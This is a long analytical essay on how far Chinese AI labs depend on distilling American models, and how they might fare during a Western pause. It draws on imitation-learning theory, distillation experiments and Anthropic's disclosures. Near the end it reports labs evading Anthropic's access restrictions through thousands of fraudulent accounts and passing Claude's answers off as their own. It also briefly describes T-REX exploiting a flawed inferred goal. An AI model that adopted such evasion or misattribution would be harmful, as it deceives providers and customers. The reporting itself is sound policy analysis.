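A follower would have reason to move its staff from copying to research. Benhabib and Spiegel consider this in passing. If researchers can do either, copying produces faster progress when the gap is wide and research when it is narrow, and under simple assumptions everyone switches at once when the gap falls below a threshold. Suppose a lab puts all its effort into copying, with $k = 2$, but could gain 7.5 points a year if it put the same people on research. Up to the pause it looks like the last row of the table. About four months after the leader freezes, the gap has halved and copying becomes less productive than research, so the lab switches. It draws level about ten months into the pause and is nearly 9 points ahead after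 two years, although its record before the pause would have suggested that it could never overtake.

An instant switch of all staff from copying to original research is the extreme case. Some Chinese labs already spend heavily on experiments, so part of the switch has happened, and the obstacles that Acemoglu and colleagues describe would slow the rest. Still, the rate at which labs progress on their own while copying is cheap probably underestimates the rate they would reach with nothing to copy.

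AI tools could raise the follower's own rate further. In April 2026 Ho, at Epoch AI, described the help that frontier labs got from their own models as perhaps noticeable, but he expected it to matter much more within a few years. While the leader keeps going, it benefits most from these tools because it has the best models and the most chips to run them on. During a pause that advantage fades, because a follower that has caught up has research tools about as good as the leader's and is free to use them. Suppose a follower with an own rate of 3 catches up after a year and its rate then doubles every year. It would lead by about 4 points after a two-year freeze and about 65 after a five-year freeze, compared with 3 and 12 if its rate stayed constant. The doubling is arbitrary, but the example shows why an estimate good enough for a short pause could be useless for a long one.

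Scarce compute, however, would tend to slow the follower. Ho guesses that training on stronger models' output lets a lab reach broad capabilities with several times less compute. During a pause, that saving would shrink as the lab learned what it could from existing models, and further improvements would require compute-heavy experiments of its own. A lab with a fixed stock of chips might also find each gain harder than the one before. If a follower that improves by 7.5 points a year on its own drew level with the leader, and its rate then fell steadily, halving every year, its lead would stay below about 11 points however long the pause lasted.

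Chip supply will also change. Ho thinks that export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips at home will keep the gap between the two countries from narrowing much for two or three years, but is much less sure after that. The own rate may therefore be a good deal lower for a two-year pause than for a ten-year one, and evidence from today's Chinese labs applies mainly to the two-year pause.

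## Whether a model trained by imitation can surpass its teacher

The economic models take a follower's own rate of progress as given. For an AI lab, that rate depends partly on whether a model trained to copy a stronger one can surpass it. If it can't, a lab that relied entirely on distillation could not get past the frontier during a pause. Most of the theory comes from work on robots and games, where researchers call this kind of training imitation learning.

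### Why copying tends to stop at the teacher

In supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, the quantity that training tries to make small, averaged over all the answers $y$ that the teacher might give to a question $x$, is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x) \;=\; H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's. The first term on the right, $H(p)$, measures how much the teacher's answers vary, and the student can't affect it. The second, $D(p\,\|\,q)$, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they match exactly and positive otherwise. The best possible outcome of this training is therefore an exact copy, mistakes included.

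This kind of training even penalises a student for being better than its teacher. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 40%. A student that copies those proportions has an average loss of 0.67. A student that is right 99% of the time has a loss of 1.85, because it gives almost no probability to the wrong answer that the teacher often chose. More training would push it back towards 60%.

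Learning from several teachers doesn't by itself let a student surpass the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a student that has unlimited data and whose teachers each answer an equal, random share of the questions. The student learns the average of their probabilities, so its score is the average of their scores and can't exceed the best teacher's.

These results apply to a student that trains only on the teachers' answers and then gives answers in the proportions it learned. Labs also train on other data, and they can change how the finished model picks its answers.

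### Mistakes on long tasks

A student may also perform much worse than its teacher, especially on tasks with many steps. A program that learns to steer by imitating a good driver has examples only of the positions a good driver gets into. After one bad turn, it is in a position its examples don't cover, so its next decision is likely to be worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose that the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, measured in the situations the teacher encounters, and that each step can cost at most 1. Over $T$ steps the student's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ and the teacher's, $J(\pi^*)$, satisfy

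$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation of the squared term. The student makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it makes a mistake at each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the expected number of mistakes is 0.055 over 10 steps and 4.9 over 100 steps, about ninety times as many for a task ten times as long.

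The teacher can reduce this damage by correcting the student. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method for this called DAgger. The student attempts the task, the teacher marks what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on all the corrections so far before trying again. If a single mistake does at most $u$ damage once the teacher takes over, the total damage is roughly $uT\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ now measured in the student's own situations. When the teacher can recover from mistakes within a few steps, $u$ is small and the damage grows in proportion to the length of the task. When one mistake ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and correction doesn't help in the worst case.

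Labs such as DeepSeek already use a similar method, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers token by token. Gwern's *‘knowledge distillation’ directory* lists it as "DAgger for LLMs". It requires a teacher that will still respond, so blocking access would seem to hurt most on long tasks.

Later theory weakens that conclusion. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the squared growth came from how earlier researchers had set up the problem. They studied a single network that handles every step and is trained with the logarithmic loss, which language models use. If the teacher always makes the same choice in the same situation, the student's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, and not at all if the total reward is fixed, as when only final success counts. In their tests on a simulated walking robot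 and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with length.

Language models usually vary their answers, though. For teachers that do so, Foster and colleagues proved that squared growth can remain unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. In their experiments with language generation, length mostly had no effect, but they describe those results as more nuanced. They also proved that, without further assumptions, having a teacher available to correct the student gives no advantage over a good set of recorded examples, although they accept that it may help in practice.

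All of these results concern how far a student falls short of its teacher. The bound limits how badly the student can do, so it doesn't rule out a student that outperforms the teacher.

### Averaging out random errors

In the simplest case, a student surpasses a teacher that knows the right answer but often makes mistakes. Suppose the teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, at 4% each. A student that copies these proportions is also right 60% of the time, but one that always gives the answer it considers most likely will be right almost every time, because the right answer is fifteen times as common as any wrong one.

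The student can benefit from even a rough estimate of how often the teacher gives each answer. If it saw five of the teacher's answers to the question and repeated the most common one, choosing at random in a tie, it would be right about 89% of the time. With fifteen answers, it would be right more than 99% of the time.

Voting backfires where the teacher has a settled misconception. Imagine a test with 80 questions of the kind just described and 20 on which the teacher gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The expected scores are:

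| Who answers | 80 questions with scattered errors | 20 questions with a settled error | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, answering once | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Student copying the teacher's proportions | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Student giving the commonest answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Teacher, taking the commonest of many answers | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The student beats a single answer from its teacher by 28 points, yet it does worse than the teacher on the 20 questions where the teacher is usually wrong. It can score no higher than the share of questions on which the teacher's most common answer is right. The bottom row matters for comparisons between labs because the teacher's owner can ask it the same question many times and take a vote. The student is no more accurate than that vote, but it is cheaper to run because it answers only once.

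Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. The models picked moves using a temperature setting like the one in distillation. When the temperature is near zero, a model almost always plays the move it gives the highest probability. At that setting, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, well above every player they had learned from.

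The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random blunders, while a 1500 player is not simply a 2000 player with blunders added. The training games fit this explanation, since stronger players' moves in the same position varied less. The improvement from the low temperature was concentrated in a few critical positions, and it raised the chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per move examined.

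Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. During a pause, a follower could use the method to recover correct answers that the leader's models already give some of the time. It would not extend the frontier much if the leader were already taking votes over its models' answers.

### Combining several teachers

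A student can also learn different things from different teachers. Zhang and colleagues proved that this works when each teacher is reliable in one area and guesses elsewhere, provided the student again picks its most likely answer.

Suppose one teacher is perfect at maths, another at law and a third at chemistry, and each chooses at random among ten answers in the other two subjects. On a test divided equally among the subjects, each teacher scores 40%. A student trained on all three sees the right answer to a maths question 40% of the time and each wrong answer about 7% of the time. The student also scores 40% if it samples answers in those proportions, as the proof about averages requires, but it scores 100% if it always gives the most common answer.

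Real teachers overlap much more than this and learn from much the same web pages, so they probably share some misconceptions that voting would not remove. A lab that learned from several American models could still score higher on a broad index than any one of them by matching the best model in each field, but it would not beat the best model in any single field. Once it had pooled what the existing models knew, this source of progress would run out too.

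### Working out what the teacher was trying to do

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method for inferring what a player was attempting from imperfect play. It starts with a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network learns to assign points to each moment of play so that better-ranked demonstrations receive higher totals. A second program is then trained with reinforcement learning to collect as many of those points as possible, without ever seeing the true score.

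T-REX was tested on eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. A standard program that copied the demonstrations scored below their average in all eight.

| Game | Best demonstration | Program that copies | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
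| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX got its Q*bert score by repeatedly luring an enemy into jumping off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. In Hero it scored nothing, probably because the inferred goal was wrong for situations unlike the demonstrations. In Pong the inferred goal favored long games that nobody won decisively. Results were also mixed when the teachers were human beginners, with T-REX beating the best of them in three of five games.

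The rankings did not have to be very accurate. Paid volunteers got between 12% and 37% of the comparisons wrong when they ranked the clips, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight Atari games. In simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations in the order a learning program had produced them, and on most tests this worked about as well as true rankings.

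In principle a follower could do something similar with successive versions of a leader's model. It would treat the newer version's answers as better, learn what distinguishes them from the older version's, and train its own model further in that direction to try to surpass the newest version. But the further the follower's model moved from the examples, the less reason there would be to trust the inferred goal, and RL would train the model to exploit any flaw in that goal. The method suits tasks where nobody can write down what success means, since a model can be trained directly on a computer's check where one exists.

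### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known program to surpass its teachers is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, where a computer can determine the winner exactly. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo in stages, starting with imitation. A network trained on 30 million positions from online games learned to predict the expert's next move 57% of the time.

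In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a copy of the imitation network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. The new network beat the old one in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

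DeepMind then added search, in which the program explores possible continuations before moving, and another network that estimates who is winning. In October 2015 the complete system beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Inside the search, the imitation network worked better than the stronger RL network, presumably because human players consider a wider range of promising moves.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on what a system can learn. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and knew only the rules. At each turn it searched ahead, which usually produced a better move than its neural network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the move the search chose and the game's eventual winner, and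 the improved network made the next search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero was therefore still trained by imitation, but its teacher was the same network using search, so the teacher improved whenever the network did. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice of move without searching and 5,185 when it searched. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

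AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but had also learned from human games, by 89 games to 11.

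The results needed a great deal of computing. In the three-day run the program played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts around 150 moves, the typical length Silver and colleagues gave in the 2016 paper, that is more than nine years of play. DeepMind could fit it into three days only by running many games at once.

### What a follower would need to keep going

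Imitation alone leaves a student close to its teacher, even after voting and pooling. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, also believes that a distilled model cannot surpass the model it learns from. Imitation followed by RL doesn't have this limit, because RL rewards success even where the teacher would have failed. Chinese labs already use RL, so the effect of a pause on them depends partly on how much harder RL becomes without new examples from a stronger model.

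A model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from reinforcement learning (RL). If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it needs about a thousand attempts for each success it can learn from. If training on a stronger model's worked examples first raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs only about ten, so copying cuts the computing for that problem by a factor of a hundred. Once a follower caught up with a leader that had stopped improving, it would have no examples for problems the leader couldn't solve, and would need the full amount of computing to learn each new one, as the leader used to. It could reduce that amount by working up through problems of gradually increasing difficulty, but somebody would have to write those problems.

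A Go program generates its own training problems by playing itself, because every game gives it new positions and an opponent of exactly its own strength. A language model needs to be given tasks that are hard enough to teach it something but not so hard that it always fails. Existing models can write many of these, but they would be less reliable at writing tasks they couldn't solve themselves.

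Reliable checking is probably the hardest part of a teacher's role to replace, except in fields such as maths and programming, where the checker can be less capable than the student. The failures of T-REX show what can happen when a program has to learn what counts as success from examples instead. A follower short of new teachers would therefore tend to improve fastest in maths and programming, and slowest in work that only an expert can judge.

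## Experiments on training from another model's output

Experiments since 2023 suggest that what a language model gains from training on a stronger model's answers depends on what it already knows and on whether the answers include the stronger model's reasoning.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Within months of ChatGPT's release, several groups had fine-tuned open models on its answers and reported results nearly as good as the original. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of them. About 70 paid raters then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 questions, without knowing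 which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The raters were mostly responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy with the most training data also used a list 81% of the time, and ChatGPT used one again 83% of the time when asked a second time. The copies also sounded as confident as ChatGPT when they were wrong. On tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The table gives their scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

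| Starting model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |

The last column shows that copying ChatGPT on a narrow task worked. Trained on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test, the larger model made up 7 of the 11 points by which it had trailed ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues argued that to copy everything ChatGPT could do, a lab would need a set of examples closer in size to the pre-training data, which was about a thousand times larger than theirs. Starting from a bigger model helped much more than adding imitation data. They concluded that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use the knowledge it already has.

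They tried only plain fine-tuning on conversations that happened to be online. They did not choose questions to target the students' weaknesses or use ChatGPT as a grader.

### Reasoning traces and the students of DeepSeek-R1

ChatGPT's answers in 2023 showed little of the work behind them, but reasoning models write out long traces in which they break a problem into steps, check results and start again when one is wrong. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) credits models that show their traces, such as DeepSeek-R1, with making it possible to train small models on them. If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows, training on traces should help a lot with problems that depend more on reasoning than on knowledge.

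The results roughly fit that expectation. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's traces, without RL, and Epoch AI compares the resulting models with R1. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and MATH is a collection of competition problems. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
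|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

No student beat R1 on any of the three tests, and the gap widened as the students got smaller. The smallest still solved most of the MATH problems but did only a little better than guessing on GPQA, which requires much more knowledge. The largest student is about a twentieth of R1's size but needs almost as much computing per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

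These scores are approximate. When Guha and colleagues tested the 7B student, it scored 33.2% on GPQA, 16 points lower than in Epoch AI's table.

Their own 7B model gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on 1.2 million examples with reasoning traces, and its average over twelve tests rose from 24.0% to 55.3%. Its score rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on the 2025 AIME but fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Much as in 2023, the model got better at working through problems without gaining much knowledge.

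### How much computing copying saves

Epoch AI's Anson Ho used models distilled from R1 to estimate how much compute distillation saves. He found that a distilled model needs several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Because the two figures differed so much, he distrusted both as a guide to general ability and looked for evidence that covers more skills.

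The open model Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Ho treats the sixfold saving in tokens as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. He also thinks OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet in head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on tests of factual recall, which again suggests that knowledge is hard to pass on to a smaller model.

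Ho takes this as weak evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability by a factor of several, but probably not ten. He warns that his examples use different measures, tokens in one and parameters in another, and that distilled models may be tuned to the benchmarks.

Sources differ on how the student models in the R1 experiment were trained, which affects who could repeat it. Epoch AI writes that the students learned from R1's full list of probabilities for each token. Guha and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on the text of questions, traces and answers. If Guha and colleagues are right, an outsider who obtained a closed model's traces could use the same method.

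### R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without examples

DeepSeek also tested training without worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which started from the pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped supervised fine-tuning. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in maths, coding, logic and similar fields. A program rewarded attempts that gave the correct answer in the required format, regardless of the model's reasoning.

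Over 10,400 steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took a majority vote over several answers. Its answers grew longer, and it began to review its own work without anyone showing it how.

The table compares R1-Zero with R1, which was trained on worked examples, mostly from DeepSeek's own models, and with further rounds of RL. It also includes OpenAI's o1, using the scores DeepSeek reports for the December 2024 version.

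| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Chinese maths olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% | not given |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider) | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 46.6% | 83.3% | not given |

R1-Zero matched o1 on AIME and GPQA, where a program can check the answer. But it was poor at following instructions and editing code, and its reasoning was hard to read because it mixed English and Chinese. An early version of R1 scored only 59.0% on AIME after fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples. DeepSeek attributes this to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%.

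DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in R1-Zero's pre-training data contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", though it denies adding any on purpose. The data also included a lot of mathematical and coding text with reasoning in it. R1-Zero therefore shows that a lab can teach a model to reason without deliberately copying a stronger one, but not that it could have done so if OpenAI had never existed. Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, says that Microsoft recently trained a model to reason from scratch in the same way. He doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from the text it used, because the internet is now full of them. A pause would leave that text online, so this weakness in the experiment matters less for predicting what Chinese labs could do during a pause than for judging how much they have relied on American ones.

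R1-Zero's training run was also smaller than a common estimate suggests. The settings in DeepSeek's paper imply 5.3 million attempts, which would total about 200 billion tokens even if every attempt had reached the maximum length. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the first RL phase of R1, which used the same number of attempts per step, was roughly 2 trillion tokens, and that now looks much too high. The 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for three Chinese labs' exchanges with Claude would then be about as much text as R1-Zero's entire run, or more. This makes copied text look like a larger share of the work than Epoch AI's figure does.

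### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best

Guha and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence for Lambert's observation that a weaker model often makes a better teacher. They ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, changing one step of the recipe at a time. In each, they produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7B model on them and averaged its scores on eight maths, coding and science tests.

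| Teacher | Student's average when the teacher wrote coding examples | Student's average when the teacher wrote maths examples |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft) | 29.0% | 30.6% |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although R1 outscores it by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on a test built from Indian engineering entrance exams. The two best teachers in the comparison are Chinese models that anyone can download, so a Western pause would not make either unavailable.

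The choice of questions mattered more than the choice between those two teachers. The student trained on the best source of coding questions averaged 17 points more than the one trained on the worst. Discarding the teacher's wrong answers made no significant difference, and asking the teacher each question 16 times worked about as well as finding 16 times as many questions. A lab with good questions and a decent teacher can therefore build a large training set fairly easily. These results are consistent with Lambert's view that getting the questions is now often the hardest part.

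A 7B student may be unable to follow a very strong teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that such a teacher's traces can be too long or complex for a small student, which may do better with shorter reasoning from a smaller model. It recommends choosing a teacher that suits the student's current ability. By that reasoning, the leading Chinese models are better able than any 7B student to learn from the strongest Western ones, so these results probably understate what Chinese labs would lose if new Western teachers stopped appearing.

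### Teachers that score the student's own words

On-policy distillation, the token-by-token scoring that DeepSeek and Zhipu AI use, also tends to work best with a teacher that isn't the strongest. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two larger teachers of roughly equal ability for training a small Qwen3 model. The teacher whose way of reasoning was closer to the student's gave consistently better results.

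*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that students learned quickly from teachers that were easy to imitate but soon stopped improving, while the strongest teachers could be too different from the student to help. The most useful teachers were stronger than the student but not too different from it, and their scores separated the student's correct answers from its wrong ones.

The student's size affects which teacher works best. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) estimated how closely each teacher's corrections matched the changes that would most improve the student. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, the best teacher was a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution. For one with 1.7 billion, an outside model with 8 billion was the better teacher on a reading test. In the same study, teachers helped much more with the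 student's wrong answers than with its right ones.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examines what on-policy distillation improves by comparing the share of problems a student solves in one attempt with the share it solves at least once in many attempts. Distillation raised the single-attempt share for every student, but never above the student's many-attempts share before training. The many-attempts share usually rose by 10 percentage points or less. Most of the gain came from problems the student could already solve some of the time, so distillation mainly made the student more reliable.

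Chinese developers use on-policy distillation with their own specialist models as teachers. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi and Peking University, gives the most detailed account. It measures how much of the gap between the untrained student and its specialist teachers each method closed.

On software engineering, on-policy distillation closed 95% of the gap between student and teacher. Fine-tuning on the specialists' finished answers, which is closer to what a customer of a closed model can do, closed 65%. On following instructions, the student fine-tuned this way matched its teacher. Ma and colleagues also found that on-policy distillation was stable only when teacher and student were built from the same starting model, and no American model shares a starting model with a Chinese one. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's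 Nemotron-Cascade 2 also use versions of the technique.

### Students that beat their teachers

In theory, a student model can outperform its teacher if it filters out the teacher's random errors or has strengths of its own. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues filtered out such errors.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested whether a strong model could learn from a weaker one, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, released in 2019. With an extra training term that let GPT-4 keep its own answer when it was confident, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. This was well above its teacher but below what GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers. GPT-4 could outperform its teacher because of what it had learned in pre-training. To benefit in the same way during a pause, a Chinese lab would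 first have to build a base model stronger than the American models it was learning from.

Later studies found students overtaking their teachers during on-policy distillation, but by smaller margins and with the two models much closer in strength. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1% on six tests, mostly competition maths, against 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. That result required a modified method, and the same student reached only about 66% with ordinary on-policy distillation.

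In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), a small student working on tasks with many steps substantially overtook its larger teacher partway through training, then lost much of its lead. At first the teacher mostly corrected the student's weak decisions. As training went on, it also trained the student out of good decisions that the teacher would not have made. The researchers preserved the student's lead by switching off the teacher's influence wherever the student had succeeded and the teacher disagreed.

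The clearest case at large scale is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues trained specialist versions of the model in five fields, then distilled them into one student, which equalled or beat the specialists on most tests. The student scored 84.4% on one maths competition, against 82.6% for its teacher, but was 2.2 points worse at following instructions. These margins are small. The specialists had learned their skills through RL, so distillation combined abilities that Xiaomi had already built.

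The experiments with language models used teachers well below the frontier at the time, so a student that beat its teacher was still far from surpassing the best models. The successful students also needed a source of ability besides the teacher, such as stronger pre-training or feedback on which of their answers were right. Chinese labs have both, but the studies don't show how much these would improve a model that already matched the best in the world.

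### The comparison nobody has run

To measure how much distillation from American models improved a leading Chinese model, researchers would have to train it twice under otherwise identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the base model nor its training data, and the distilled text is scattered across the records of several American companies. The training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and, on Epoch AI's projections, more than $1 billion by 2027. The result might also go out of date quickly, because a strong model's help in grading a problem that takes 10,000 tokens to solve probably differs from its help with one that takes 10 million.

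Smaller experiments are a poor substitute because models are now trained differently. For the R1 students, the only added training was fine-tuning on traces. In the best current models, that fine-tuning is an early stage followed by a great deal of RL, and Lambert argues that distillation now accounts for less of the final result. A result like the 31-point gain of Guha and colleagues' model therefore can't be carried over to a model like Kimi K3. Most of these studies also used open teacher models whose traces anyone could read. Chinese labs that copy Claude or GPT have to get around Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts to hide the traces, and may end up with worse examples.

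CNAS would like to see controlled experiments across more methods and model sizes. Training a series of students, each closer in ability to its teacher than the last, would show whether copying helps less near the frontier, as the economic models of catch-up assume. To learn about a pause, researchers would also have to remove the teacher and measure how fast the student keeps improving through RL. R1-Zero is probably the closest published example, but it was a single run on problems with checkable answers that humans already knew how to solve.

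## What access records and documents show about copying

Experiments can't establish how much Chinese labs copy American models in practice, so the evidence comes mainly from the American companies, which can see who queries their models, and from papers and patents published by Chinese researchers. Some finished models also show signs of what they were trained on.

### Anthropic's two disclosures

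Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had nonetheless held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted Claude's skill in coding and agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out many steps on its own. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and grading. It also had Claude produce censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those topics.

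MiniMax's behaviour is the clearest sign that a follower values access to the newest model. Anthropic found MiniMax's data-collection campaign while MiniMax was still training the model the data was for. When Anthropic released a new Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The strongest model has often not been the best teacher in controlled experiments, but MiniMax evidently expected the newer Claude to be worth the switch.

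Lambert suggests in Interconnects that Claude Opus 4.6 was a more valuable teacher than earlier versions of Claude because no other model quite matched it at agentic work. He expected that advantage to shrink within months, as it already had in maths, where a lab can now learn from many models.

Anthropic followed this campaign from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's model, but it published no estimate of how much the model gained.

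Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave figures for five of them. The daily averages below are those figures divided by the number of days.

| Firm | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count | Average per day in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
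| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | none | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them from Alibaba. The total depends heavily on how long Anthropic counted each firm's exchanges. If DeepSeek had kept up its July pace for three months, it would have reached about 80 million.

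DeepSeek's copying also deserves more weight under the new figures, which show that in two weeks of July it held about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had previously attributed to it. Lambert's lower assessment in February was fair at the time. He wrote that 150,000 exchanges were barely enough for a serious experiment, guessed that a small team had run them without most of the company knowing, and expected a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

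### What the exchanges were for

Much of this traffic came from labs serving their customers rather than collecting worked examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anyone who judged Kimi by those answers was judging Claude, which is a reason for some caution about customers' opinions of Chinese models.

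Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude grade the answers in conversations between users and Xiaomi's own models, or turn those conversations into better training examples. Alibaba's campaign was closest to what people usually mean by distillation. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, converted them into supervised fine-tuning examples, and trained three successive versions of its Qwen models on them.

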